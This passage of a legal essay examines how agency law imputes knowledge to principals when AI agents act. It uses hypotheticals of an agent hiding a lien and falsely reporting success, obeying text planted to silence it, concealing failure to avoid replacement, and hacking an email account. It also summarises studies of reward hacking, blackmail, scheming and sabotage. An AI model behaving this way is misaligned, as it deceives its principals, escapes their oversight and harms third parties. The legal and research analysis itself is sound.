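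A legislature could create the missing duty. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the case shows the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. SB 53 would not have helped, because it was not yet in force in June 2025 and its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act comes closer to what Marple wants, because suspicion is enough to trigger it.

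The events of June 2025 are a poor test of whether a machine's knowledge should count as its principal's, because people looked at what the machine had found. If the plaintiffs win on those events, it will be because employees knew and the company had a duty to act. If they lose, the reason will probably be that the company had no such duty. Either way, the court can avoid deciding what the automated flag would have meant legally if no one had read it.

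The months after the ban are a better test. OpenAI says that after a run of cautious responses, Van Rootselaar complained about ChatGPT's newer version and said she would use another company's model. The plaintiffs date the relevant updates to the autumn of 2025, so she was presumably using her second account by then, and OpenAI says no one at the company knew that account existed. ChatGPT had her messages in its context and used their content to decide whether to refuse, so on Chopra and White's conditions it knew what she was asking for. But OpenAI's earlier ban for describing gun violence was in the records of her first account, and there is no sign that ChatGPT had access to those records when she came back.

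## Can facts held by separate agents be added together?

The record of Van Rootselaar's ban and her later messages to ChatGPT were in separate places, as were the scooter maker's order and the laboratory report on its batteries. Courts were arguing about facts scattered in this way long before AI. Under the theory of collective knowledge, an organisation knows the sum of what its separate employees or agents know.

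### The bank and the cheques

In the 1980s, Treasury regulations required American banks to report any cash transaction over $10,000 within 15 days. A wilful failure to report was a felony if it was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

*United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (Bownes, 1987) describes a customer, James McDonough, who often withdrew large sums from one branch. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, he handed a teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and received more than $10,000 in cash in a single bundle. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. It argued that the cheques counted separately. The appeal court held that the regulations applied to the cash, which changed hands all at once.

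The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted every individual on trial, including McDonough and two head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy, who were accused of helping the bank to avoid reporting.

The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs, so if employee A knew one facet of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, the bank knew all three. The jury could therefore combine what different employees knew about the legal duty. It didn't need to combine the withdrawals, because McDonough made each of the 31 at one teller's window and each was over the limit by itself. Erickson, in *Structural Scienter*, describes the case differently, as one where a report was due only on the total of several withdrawals involving different tellers.

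The bank objected that the instruction allowed the jury to convict it just for having poor internal communications. Bownes replied that companies divide their work, and knowledge of it, into small components, and that a company's knowledge is the aggregate of those components. Otherwise a company could plead innocence because no single employee knew enough to understand what the information meant. This is a good argument against a company that divides tasks to avoid knowing what it is doing. But Bownes applied it to the structure "common to all large corporations", so the government did not have to show that the bank had a bad reason for dividing its knowledge.

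To convict the bank, the jury had to find that it had acted wilfully as well as knowingly. Wilfulness required either that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference". In judging indifference, the jury was to consider how the bank trained its staff, checked their compliance and responded to warnings.

The jury may not have needed to combine what different employees knew, because it heard a good deal of evidence that particular employees knew enough by themselves. A former teller, Simona Wong, testified that she had learned from Murphy that the withdrawals were reportable, and that Murphy had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". An auditor had discussed the reporting of multiple transactions with both head tellers. Other employees guessed that McDonough was a bookie and suspected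 that he was arranging his withdrawals to avoid reports. On 7 August 1984 the branch learned from investigators that the transactions were reportable. It still had about a week to report the withdrawal of 31 July, but did not do so. Murphy's acquittal suggests that the jury doubted some of this evidence, but the verdict doesn't show whether it relied on one employee's knowledge or combined the knowledge of several.

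### The contractor with other clients

The False Claims Act makes a contractor pay three times the government's losses, plus penalties, if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth.

*United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (Tatel 2010) concerned a company that advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling radioactively contaminated materials. The company had promised to avoid conflicts of interest and repeatedly certified that it had none, while working for businesses involved in such recycling. The jury awarded the government $78 for breach of contract. Liability for the false claims, which depended on what the company knew, came to about $6.5 million in trebled damages and penalties.

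The trial judge had told the jury to combine what all the employees and agents knew into "one collective pool of information". If the pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims, the jury could find that the company had acted knowingly. The appeal court in Washington ordered a new trial. Judge Tatel objected that the company could be liable under this instruction even if no individual knew about both the government contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. He said Congress had not meant to punish honest mistakes or mere negligence, and he adopted another court's description of the theory as "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge".

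Tatel distinguished the bank's case partly by saying that the guilty intent there had depended on specific employees, though the jury was also allowed to convict the bank for organisational indifference. His better argument came from the wording of the False Claims Act, which already deals with the companies Bownes had worried about, those that keep knowledge in compartments. If a contractor's structure prevented it from learning that its claims were false, a plaintiff can use that structure to prove deliberate ignorance or recklessness. Without proof of either, the contractor is not liable. The company could still lose the new trial, because there was evidence that some employees knew of both the contract and the conflicting work.

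### Fraud on investors

Investors who sue a company for securities fraud must prove scienter, which means intent to deceive or severe recklessness. The regional federal appeals courts, known as circuits, disagree about whose state of mind counts as the company's. In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), the Fifth Circuit looked to the state of mind of the officials who made, ordered or approved the false statement or supplied information for it, and refused to consider the collective knowledge of the staff in general.

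In *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc.*, Posner (2008) gives the example of a clerk who accidentally overstates a company's earnings and senior managers who carelessly repeat the figure to investors. The statement is false, but nobody meant to deceive anyone, and Posner would not attribute to the company a state of mind that none of its employees had.

Tellabs did not benefit from this reasoning. It had told investors that demand for its two most important products was strong, although its largest customer had halved its orders for one and the other was not shipping. Posner found it very hard to believe that no senior manager involved knew this. He added that investors do not have to name the liar when they sue. If General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year and the true number was zero, someone who approved the announcement must have known it was false.

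Posner's General Motors example infers that some unnamed individual was guilty, though courts sometimes cite it in support of collective scienter. In *Teamsters Local 445 Freight Division Pension Fund v. Dynex Capital Inc.*, Walker (2008) wrote that a complaint may leave the guilty person unnamed, but that to win, the investors must prove that some agent of the company had scienter. The investors' complaint fell short. It alleged that executives had access to loan-collection data that would have revealed why the company's bonds were failing, but not that anyone had compiled the data into a report showing it.

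The Sixth Circuit sought a middle position in *Omnicare* (2014). According to Erickson, the court would also count the state of mind of senior managers who tolerated or recklessly disregarded a false statement, even if they had no part in making it. Simpson Thacher's *Sixth Circuit* (2016) describes a case two years later in which the same court took a narrower view. An executive at General Cable had allegedly known of theft and accounting errors in Brazil for months before he reported them. The court imputed his knowledge to the company but not his state of mind, because he had made no public misstatement. Erickson found that by 2024 the Second and Ninth Circuits had shown some openness to collective scienter, but neither had relied on it to let a case proceed.

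### Why facts add up and intentions do not

The General Cable decision treats knowledge and intent differently, and there is a logical reason for this. Suppose one of Isabella's assistants knows that Maisie has a lien on plot 14, and another knows that Henry's land is plot 14. Together, these facts imply that Maisie has a lien on Henry's land, whoever draws the conclusion. Logicians use the term "distributed knowledge" for what follows from the combined facts known to a group's members.

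Intentions don't combine in this way. A clerk who means to type the right figure and a manager who means to report it honestly do not together have an intention to deceive. People can share an intention, as Posner says of judges who agree on how to decide a case, but then each of them has it.

Distributed knowledge may be knowledge that nobody actually has, so a court that attributes it to a principal is choosing who should bear a loss. That choice is easier to defend when the only question is whether Isabella takes land subject to a lien. If Junius sues her for fraud over the forged Vermeer, combining the facts can establish what a guilty person would have had to know, but not that anyone was guilty. Failing to connect the facts is usually careless, but in a bad enough case it is reckless, and under some laws, including the False Claims Act, recklessness satisfies the knowledge requirement.

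### The German duty to organise knowledge

German law treats organisations differently under its rules on *Wissenszurechnung*, the attribution of knowledge. Section 166 of the Civil Code charges a principal with what its representative knows, much as American law does. In a 1996 case about the sale of contaminated land, the Federal Court of Justice went further and held that an organisation must arrange its internal communications properly. Its staff should record facts that are likely to matter later, pass them to colleagues who need them, and check the files when there is reason to. If they don't, the court may treat the organisation as knowing what it would have known if they had.

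The court reasoned that someone who deals with an organisation should be no worse off, and no better off, than someone who deals with an individual. An individual has all the relevant facts in one head, so an organisation can't excuse its ignorance by saying that the facts were scattered. But individuals also forget things, so an organisation need not keep every trivial fact forever or search all its files before every sale.

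The German rule is narrower than the instruction in the bank's case, which added up everything employees knew in their jobs. It is wider than American imputation as DeMott describes it, because it also covers what staff should have known but didn't. Its closest American parallel is a duty to inspect that Henry himself owes the buyer, because the German duty is also the principal's own.

German courts do not establish intent this way either. In 2016, the Federal Court of Justice considered a claim for intentionally causing harm in an immoral way. It refused to find a conscious deception by piecing together, like a mosaic, what different people in a company knew.

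German scholars have discussed how these rules apply to AI since at least 2018, when Philipp Hacker published an article on attributing conduct and knowledge to those who use it. The duty to organise is fairly easy to apply to software, because a court can ask whether a company should have had its software save, forward or search for a fact, without deciding whether the software knows anything.

### Three copies of one agent

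Suppose a contractor is building a bridge for the US government, which reimburses its costs. The contractor uses three copies of the same AI agent. The copy in accounts reads a supplier's invoice for 12 lorry-loads of concrete delivered on 12 March. The copy that controls the site gate records that high winds closed the site to lorries for all but two hours that day. The copy that plans the work has read that the site's only concrete pump takes 30 minutes to empty a lorry. Each fact looks harmless alone, but together they mean that the site could have taken at most four loads, so the supplier has invented at least eight. No employee notices, and the accounts copy puts all 12 loads on the contractor's next bill to the government.

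If the copies have no shared memory, they are like three employees who trained together but never speak. If a court treats each copy as knowing what is in its context, and the supplier is not the contractor's agent, then on Bownes's reasoning the contractor knows all three facts. It probably also knows that the invoice is false, since that follows from the three facts by arithmetic. This would extend the bank's case, where the jury was adding up knowledge of a legal duty. The combined knowledge still would not make the contractor's conduct wilful.

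On Tatel's reasoning, the contractor is liable for a false claim only if the government can prove something like recklessness, for instance that the contractor paid large invoices without checking them. A German court would ask whether the contractor should have compared the invoice with its site records before paying. That comparison is ordinary bookkeeping, so the court would probably treat the contractor as knowing that the loads were missing.

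If the copies share a memory, and the software loads the other copies' notes into the accounts copy's context before payment, the accounts copy has all three facts. A reasonable person with those facts would infer that the invoice was false, so that copy has reason to know it. This conclusion doesn't require a theory of collective knowledge. The False Claims Act requires more than reason to know, but ignoring so plain a mismatch might be reckless enough to meet its standard.

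If the notes are only available to search and the accounts copy never searches them, each copy still has only its own fact. The notes are like the loan data in *Dynex*, which executives could have consulted but nobody had put together. The answers under American law stay much the same, but the contractor's position under German law gets worse, because it has recorded the facts and made them available, and has to explain why nothing prompted its software to look them up.

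The last case adds a coordinating agent that assigns work to the three copies and can ask them for anything they have read. If it collects all three facts, it has reason to know of the fraud, as the accounts copy did. If it never asks, nothing changes for Bownes, because the contractor already knew the three facts combined. For Tatel, it matters why the agent did not ask. A contractor that never thought of the check has been careless. But if an auditor had warned the contractor about false invoices, and the contractor then limited the coordinating agent to cost totals, the government could use that design as evidence of deliberate ignorance. Under German law, the coordinating agent is the obvious one to look up the facts, and the contractor could hardly say that this was too much to expect.

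None of these arrangements would by itself make the contractor liable for securities fraud. If its executives repeat the inflated costs to investors without having heard of the mismatch, they are like Posner's managers, who were at worst careless.

### If combining is cheap

A company that says no one knew all the facts may mean that nobody had a guilty mind, or that a large organisation can't fairly be expected to put all its facts together. Software that makes facts easier to combine doesn't affect the first claim, but it considerably weakens the second. Tatel worried that the combined knowledge might include that of thousands of ordinary employees, whom no company could interview before sending each bill. Software can search all their records in seconds, which is why Perrier thinks ignorance is becoming harder to excuse.

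The idea that a company's computers might alert it to something is not new. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former US regulator of savings institutions, issued guidance on customers who split up cash transactions to avoid the same reporting law as in the bank's case. The guidance called for an institution to check its records for transactions it had to report, but only once it suspected such splitting, whether from its employees' personal knowledge or from its computer system.

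Without a suspicion, the difficult part is deciding which facts to compare. If a company's agents have saved 1,000 notes, the number of different sets of three is:

1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000

If one in a million sets of three notes looked incriminating by chance, there would be about 166 false leads. A language model can read all the notes together instead of testing each set, but it may overlook the three that matter.

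This doesn't help the bridge contractor much, because accounts departments routinely match invoices with deliveries, and the contractor knew which records to compare. The case would be different if the fraud showed up only when someone compared the invoice with a record that nobody in accounts would normally consult. Failing to run that search isn't reckless merely because the search would have taken a second. The German test handles this well because it depends on whether there was a reason to look. By that test, banning Van Rootselaar gave OpenAI a reason to watch for a second account, and the dispute would be over how easily OpenAI could have recognised one.

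Bownes assumed that knowledge is divided in any large company. With copies of an AI agent, the division is often just a setting. The contractor could have given all three jobs to one copy with one memory, which would have left nothing to add together. So it is reasonable to ask a principal why it kept its agents' memories apart. Sometimes it will have a good reason, as the purchasing service does when it keeps one customer's laboratory reports from another.

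## What if the AI agent deceives its principal?

Suppose Isabella's AI agent reads the letter about Maisie's lien, emails Henry about it, and then tells Isabella that the land is free of claims. If Bernard had done this, his dishonesty alone would not have helped her, because the law imputes an agent's knowledge to the principal whether or not the agent passes it on. But the law makes an exception for some disloyal agents, depending on what the agent was trying to achieve.

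### The adverse-interest exception

Under section 5.04 of the third Restatement, the law does not impute an agent's knowledge to the principal if the agent acts adversely to the principal in a transaction or matter, intending to act "solely for the agent's own purposes or those of another person". The adverse conduct has to concern the matter in dispute, so Isabella could not avoid imputation of what Bernard knew about the land by showing that he had padded his expenses. An agent who harms the principal through incompetence lacks the necessary intention. Because of the word "solely", the exception also does not cover agents who act for both themselves and the principal, as most people who work for commission do.

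The exception has two limits. First, the law still imputes the agent's knowledge if that is necessary to protect a third party who dealt with the principal in good faith. So Junius can treat Isabella as knowing what Bernard knew about the forged Vermeer, even if Bernard was conspiring with the forger. A third party who knew or had reason to know of the agent's disloyalty has not dealt in good faith. Second, the law imputes the knowledge if the principal ratifies what the agent did or knowingly keeps a benefit from it. If Isabella learns how Bernard made the sale and keeps Junius's money, the law treats her as knowing what Bernard knew.

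The Ninth Circuit's *4.13 Adverse Interest Exception*, a model jury instruction last updated in August 2026, includes both limits and adds the sole-actor rule. Under that rule, the jury may still hold the company liable if the disloyal agent was its only representative or the officer in charge of it, provided the agent acted within its authority. The usual explanation is that such a company has nobody else for the agent to tell.

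The sole-actor rule could matter for AI agents that run part of a business alone. If Isabella's museum company leaves its land purchases to one agent and nobody reviews them, Maisie could argue that the agent was the company's only representative for those purchases. The analogy is imperfect because Isabella still receives reports. But if she never read them, she can hardly claim that false reports deceived her.

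### Total abandonment

Refco was a large American brokerage. Its chief executive had used a series of loans, apparently starting in 1998, to hide hundreds of millions of dollars of bad debt. Refco sold shares to the public in August 2005, disclosed the loans in October and soon went bankrupt. A trustee acting for unsecured creditors then sued Refco's auditors, lawyers and bankers, alleging that they had helped with the fraud or negligently missed it.

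The defendants relied on *in pari delicto*, the doctrine that a court will not help one wrongdoer recover from another. It barred the trustee's claims only if the insiders' fraud counted as Refco's own. DeMott's *Further Perspectives on Corporate Wrongdoing, In Pari Delicto, and Auditor Malpractice* calls agency law a bridge to other doctrines. Here, attributing the fraud to Refco under agency law gave the defendants a complete defence, unless the trustee could establish the adverse-interest exception.

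In *Kirschner v. KPMG LLP* (2010), the New York Court of Appeals declined to widen the exception. As O'Loughlin and Bonner (2012) recount in *Business Associations*, the majority required that the agent have "totally abandoned" the principal's interests. Having a conflict of interest or acting mainly for oneself is not enough. The majority kept the exception for outright theft, looting or embezzlement, where an insider defrauds the company rather than defrauding others on its behalf. Refco's insiders had profited by selling their shares to outsiders at inflated prices, so they had not stolen from Refco. The majority also refused to count the harm Refco suffered when the fraud came to light, because almost every fraud harms the company once it is discovered.

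Three judges dissented. Judge Ciparick wrote that a fraud that merely keeps an insolvent company alive can harm it, since a company, unlike a living creature, doesn't necessarily gain from surviving longer. That is a fair criticism of the majority's view of what benefits a company. The majority was more persuasive on who should bear the loss, asking why Refco's innocent creditors should do better than the innocent owners of the accounting firms.

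Under the majority's test, an AI agent that overstates its company's sales to lenders has not abandoned the company, even if it does so only to earn a higher performance score, but an agent that sends the company's money to a criminal's account probably has abandoned it.

Pennsylvania's courts take a different view of accomplices. The Allegheny Health, Education and Research Foundation, a non-profit that ran 14 hospitals, collapsed in 1998 after its officers had given its auditors false figures two years running. Its creditors alleged that the auditors knowingly approved the false figures. The board therefore believed the finances were sound and let the chief executive keep buying hospitals and medical practices. A federal judge dismissed the claim because the fraud had brought the foundation some benefit, namely more acquisitions.

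In *Official Committee of Unsecured Creditors of Allegheny Health, Education and Research Foundation* (2010), the Third Circuit reversed that decision after asking the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania what state law required. The state court had said that whether the auditors can treat the officers' fraud as the foundation's depends on whether they dealt with the foundation in good faith. Auditors who colluded with the officers cannot do so, even if the foundation gained "a peppercorn of benefit", but auditors who were merely negligent may be able to. The state court added that, where auditors have colluded, secretly falsified accounts do not benefit a company at all, because its governing body needs honest information.

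That last point applies well to AI agents. An agent that gives its managers false reports deprives them of the information they need to control it, even if the reports improve the company's credit. But the Pennsylvania court applied this reasoning only against people who were in on the deception. Maisie was not, so Isabella couldn't use it against her.

Outsiders who relied on the agent are in an even stronger position. Ron Chan, the chief executive of ChinaCast, embezzled millions from the company and misled its investors. Embezzlement is exactly what the New York majority had in mind, yet the Ninth Circuit let investors suing the company attribute Chan's guilty state of mind to it. Willamette Law Online's *In re ChinaCast Educ. Corp. Sec. Litig* (2015) summarises the holding as protecting innocent third parties who rely on an agent's apparent authority. A Harvard Law Review comment, *In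 re ChinaCast Education Corp. Securities Litigation*, concludes that the decision effectively abolishes the exception as a defence to claims by investors who relied on the market price.

### *Bilta* and *Singularis*

English judges start by asking why anyone wants to attribute the knowledge to the company. In *Bilta v Nazir* (2015), two directors had used their company, Bilta, to cheat the tax authorities. Bilta sold carbon credits, collected value added tax from customers and never paid it over, which left it with a tax debt of more than £38 million. Its liquidators sued the directors and a Swiss firm that had allegedly helped them. The defendants replied that the fraud was Bilta's own. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this, because directors who have wronged a company cannot defeat its claim by attributing their wrongdoing to it. The answer could be different if the tax authorities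 were suing Bilta.

In *Singularis v Daiwa* (2019), the bank was careless but not complicit in the fraud. Maan Al Sanea, a Saudi businessman, owned and dominated Singularis, which had about $204 million in an account with Daiwa. He told the bank to pay the money to others, and it did so despite obvious signs of fraud. When the liquidators sued, Daiwa argued that Al Sanea's fraud was the company's fraud. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because a bank's duty to refuse suspicious payment orders exists to protect the customer from someone who may be stealing from it, and the duty would be worthless if the thief's knowledge counted as the customer's. The company still lost a quarter of its damages because it was partly at fault.

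This goes further than Pennsylvania, where a careless auditor may be able to rely on the officers' knowledge. The court also avoided a mechanical sole-actor rule by not treating Al Sanea's control of the company as decisive. DeMott noted in 2003 that English courts already defined adverse interest more broadly than American ones, and did not deny the exception just because the principal had kept a benefit. In *Conway, In Pari Delicto, and the Adverse Interest Exception*, Bhaskar (2023) objects that American law often lets lawyers, auditors and banks escape liability when they repeatedly fail to protect companies from fraud, and looks to English law for a remedy.

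The English approach can still protect outsiders. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co.*, which DeMott describes, a solicitors' firm was liable for an agent who tricked a client into signing her investments over to him, even though the firm didn't know about the fraud or gain from it. The client had dealt with the agent as the firm's representative, and his private motives made no difference to her.

If an AI agent deceives Isabella and she sues its developer for supplying a defective product, the developer may argue that she knew of the problem through the agent. *Bilta* and *Singularis* suggest a good reply, which is that the developer's duty was partly to protect her from such deception, and imputing the agent's knowledge to her would cancel that duty whenever the agent deceived her.

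### A commission and a bribe

DeMott explains the exception by changing one fact in Isabella's purchase. In the original version, Bernard hid Maisie's lien to protect his commission, and the law treats Isabella as knowing what he knew. If Henry instead bribed Bernard to keep quiet, the law does not impute Bernard's knowledge to Isabella, and Maisie loses her claim to the land. The limits on the exception don't help Maisie. She did not deal with Isabella through Bernard, and if she objects that Isabella has kept the benefit of his silence, Isabella can answer that she paid for the land in good faith.

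In both versions, Bernard is greedy, deceives Isabella and gets her the land, but the temptation has a different source. Isabella agreed to the commission, which made his silence predictable, but had nothing to do with the bribe. DeMott argues that when the exception applies, factors outside both the principal's control and the incentives the principal set tend to explain the agent's conduct. There is then little risk that principal and agent had an unspoken understanding, or that the principal was gambling at the outsider's expense.

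A bribed Bernard may not have totally abandoned Isabella, since he still finds her a site for her museum. But he cheats Isabella herself, and the New York majority thought that crucial.

DeMott's account is easier to apply to software than the wording of section 5.04. A court applying the section has to find out what the agent intended, but it can answer DeMott's question by looking at instructions, rewards and outside interference, most of which leave records.

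### Four ways to hide a lien

A court that follows the Restatement could apply the exception to software only by analogy, as with imputation itself. The analogy fits some kinds of deception better than others.

Suppose the developer trained the underlying model by rewarding work that looked successful. Isabella asks her agent for land with a clear title. The agent finds the lien, fails to get Maisie to release it, and reports success anyway. Maisie should win, because this case is close to that of Bernard and his commission. The agent delivers the land, and it hides the lien because its training rewarded seeming to finish the job.

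The awkward difference is that Isabella agreed to Bernard's commission, while the developer chose the training reward without consulting her. She still has some influence, because she chose the product, can insist on seeing the title documents, and can make it clear that she would welcome a report of failure. Maisie had no say in any of this, so it's fairer for Isabella to bear the loss and try to recover it from the developer.

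Suppose Henry plants text in his correspondence telling any AI system that reads it not to mention liens, and Isabella's agent obeys. This is much like his bribery of Bernard, and Henry could never rely on Isabella's supposed knowledge himself, because he did not deal in good faith. Maisie's claim is harder to decide, because a bribed agent knows that he is betraying his principal, whereas the hijacked software may have treated Henry's text as a legitimate instruction. The software resembles an honest assistant who receives a letter, forged in Isabella's name, asking not to hear about liens. Such an assistant means to serve her, so under the wording of section 5.04 the exception would not apply and Maisie would keep her claim.

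DeMott's question leads to the opposite answer, because Henry's interference, not Isabella's incentives, explains the silence. That seems the better answer if Isabella took ordinary precautions. If she gave the agent free access to strangers' documents and skipped a cheap safeguard, Maisie has a reasonable complaint, but section 5.04 does not exclude careless principals from its exception. A court would have to create that exclusion, or hold that leaving the agent exposed was part of how Isabella chose to run it.

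In another version, the company that supplies the agent has secretly altered it to overlook problems with land the company's affiliates are selling. The supplier caused the silence for ordinary commercial reasons, so nobody has to decide whether software has purposes. If the supplier is itself Isabella's legal agent, as the purchasing service probably was for the scooter maker, it is a disloyal agent acting for its own benefit. Isabella should not be charged with knowledge of the lien as against Maisie, and the supplier cannot defend against Isabella's lawsuit by arguing that she knew.

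She would be worse off if the altered agent were selling her paintings. If Junius bought the forged Vermeer in good faith, he could hold her to what the agent knew, provided a court was willing to impute a software agent's knowledge to its principal. She would have to refund him and then sue the supplier.

Finally, suppose nobody meant the agent to hide anything. During training, the model acquired a tendency to avoid being switched off or replaced, which its developer neither wanted nor noticed. A failed purchase would lead someone to inspect the agent, so it conceals the lien.

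### Can software have purposes of its own?

There is a serious case for applying the exception to the agent with the unintended goal. Chopra and White judge what software knows by its performance. If performance is enough for knowledge, it seems it should be enough for purposes too. An agent that steers towards the same result by different routes, and hides whatever would stop it, behaves as if it had a purpose. The New York court's reasoning also applies. The court thought that a corrupt agent cannot be presumed to disclose what would expose and defeat his own scheme, and nobody would presume that this agent would do so either. Isabella's incentives don't explain the agent's silence, since she wanted to hear about liens.

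One objection is that section 5.04 concerns people who have interests of their own. Unlike an embezzler, software owns nothing and cannot keep a profit. What engineers call its goal may just be a product defect, like a car's tendency to pull to the left. Desai and Riedl point out that computer science's theory of agents has no equivalent of the fiduciary duties concerning loyalty and conflicts of interest. They want developers to add these duties to the training that aligns a system with people's values. Until that happens, an AI agent may have no loyalty to abandon.

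These points are weaker than they look. Bernard would be disloyal even if he gave away everything he gained, and section 5.04 covers agents who act entirely for someone else. A defect can also amount to a purpose if it makes the software choose one action over another to reach some result.

The practical objection is stronger. If unintended goals trigger the exception, a principal is better protected using an agent that nobody can control than using an obedient one. The same is true of human embezzlers, whose employers are deemed to know less than the employers of honest staff. But other parts of the law discourage embezzlement, because an embezzler can go to prison and usually has some assets to lose. Software can't be imprisoned and has no assets. The loss would fall on Maisie, who has no contract with Isabella or the developer.

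The word "solely" may settle many of these cases anyway. An agent that wants to avoid replacement has good reason to do most of its work well. If it buys suitable land at a good price but hides one lien, it has served both Isabella and itself, and New York's majority would impute its knowledge to her. The exception would apply only to an agent that had effectively stopped working for its principal, such as one that drained the purchase fund to pay for computers to run copies of itself.

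Who the principal is also matters. If the developer uses its own agent to buy an office, the unintended goal came from the developer's training. The developer chose the rewards, even if it didn't foresee their effects, just as employers don't foresee every effect of a bonus scheme. DeMott's reasoning therefore supports charging the developer with what the agent knew. Isabella only bought the product, so she has a better claim to the exception if she had no warning of the problem. Her claim would be much weaker if the developer had published tests showing that the model sometimes hides bad news.

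### What experiments show about motive

Researchers have found each of the relevant patterns in laboratory tests. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested, so the rates below are a poor guide to current systems. They are more useful for showing how someone might establish why an AI agent deceived its principal.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 sometimes exploited flaws in how a task was scored instead of doing the work. It did this in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at one set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%) at a broader set. METR suggested that the difference arose partly because the model could see how the research tasks were scored. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this behaviour was what the user wanted, it answered no every time. This looks like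 the agent that hides a failure because training rewarded apparent success. The model could identify what the user wanted, and the most likely reason it didn't provide it is the prospect of a good score.

Disloyalty can also come from instructions. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the models that favoured sponsored products gave users worse advice, but they were doing what a business would want from an assistant that earns it commissions. If the business is the principal, its own incentives explain the conduct and it cannot claim the exception. If the user is the principal, the business's interest looks more like Henry's bribe.

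In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested a case closer to an agent with its own purposes. They gave 16 models access to the email of a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it with a system that had different goals. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. Some models did so even when the replacement would have had the same goals. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict of goals, the models did not blackmail him.

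The experiment shows that a model can act against the company it works for without anyone asking it to, but not that the model had a lasting purpose of its own, because the researchers had written a goal into its instructions and designed the scenario to leave few other ways of protecting that goal. The company had also created the threat of replacement, as Isabella created Bernard's fear of losing his commission. On DeMott's reasoning, the company's role in creating the threat counts against applying the exception, though no reasonable employer expects blackmail when it announces a replacement.

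Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied concealment more directly in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They measured how often models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming, across 26 kinds of test. They then trained the models to read and reason about a set of principles against deception. The rate for o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. Part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested, which the researchers found reduced covert behaviour.

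The most awkward result for the law comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also became disloyal in situations unrelated to those tasks. When asked to help write software for detecting cheating, it tried to weaken that software in 12% of cases. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it cheated just as much, but most of the other misconduct disappeared.

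An unintended goal can therefore grow out of a badly designed reward. This makes it harder to distinguish an agent that hides a failure in order to look successful from one that hides it for reasons nobody chose. When a developer uses its own model, the finding supports treating both cases alike, because the incentives it set explain both. A deployer like Isabella set neither the reward nor the goal, so the finding doesn't settle her case.

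These experiments also suggest a kind of evidence that courts cannot get from human agents. An expert could run copies of Isabella's agent through the same purchase with different instructions, whereas nobody can repeat Bernard's sale without his commission to see whether he would tell the truth. Suppose the agent hides the lien in 60 of 100 runs when Isabella has told it that the deal must close by Friday, and in 4 of 100 when she has not. Her deadline then explains most of the deception, and her claim to the exception is weak. If the agent instead hides the lien in 60 of 100 runs with or without the deadline, but in none when the expert removes Henry's planted text, then Henry's text caused the deception.

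This method is more informative than reading the agent's written reasoning, which is weak evidence of motive, but it has problems too. The supplier may have changed or withdrawn the model by the time of the trial. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in about 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. Finally, Isabella can vary only her own instructions. Finding out whether the developer's training caused the deception would require comparing models trained in different ways, which usually only the developer can do.

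## What if the AI agent acts beyond its instructions?

Isabella's agent could also harm someone else while trying to do its job. Suppose she tells it to search only public records before buying Henry's land. It finds Henry's email password in a leaked list, logs in to his account, reads the letter about Maisie's lien, and buys the land anyway.

Henry may sue Isabella over the break-in, and his claim depends on whether she is liable for what the agent did. Maisie wants to enforce her lien, so she needs the agent's discovery to count as Isabella's knowledge. A prosecutor who suspects hacking must prove an intention to enter Henry's account without permission, and would have to find it in either Isabella or the software. If Bernard had done all this, a court could find the act, the knowledge and the intention in one man, and then decide which of them to attribute to Isabella. With software,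 a court may be able to attribute the act to her but still find no one who had the intention.

### Authority, scope and ratification

Under the third Restatement, an agent has actual authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. If Isabella tells Bernard to use only public records, he has no actual authority to read Henry's email.

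Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of something the principal said or did. If Isabella tells Henry that Bernard speaks for her, but privately forbids Bernard to pay more than $1 million, she is probably bound when Bernard agrees to $1.2 million. Apparent authority matters mostly for contracts, and it doesn't help Henry with the break-in because he wasn't relying on anyone's authority when it happened.

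For wrongs like the break-in, courts ask whether an employee acted within the scope of employment. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, this covers assigned work and conduct subject to the employer's control. It excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any of the employer's purposes. Disobedience alone does not take an act outside the scope, so an employer is still liable when a delivery driver speeds against orders.

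American criminal law treats companies in much the same way. A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of employment and at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee's intention counts as the company's. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld the company's conviction over an unlawful boycott, even though its purchasing agent had threatened a supplier against his managers' instructions.

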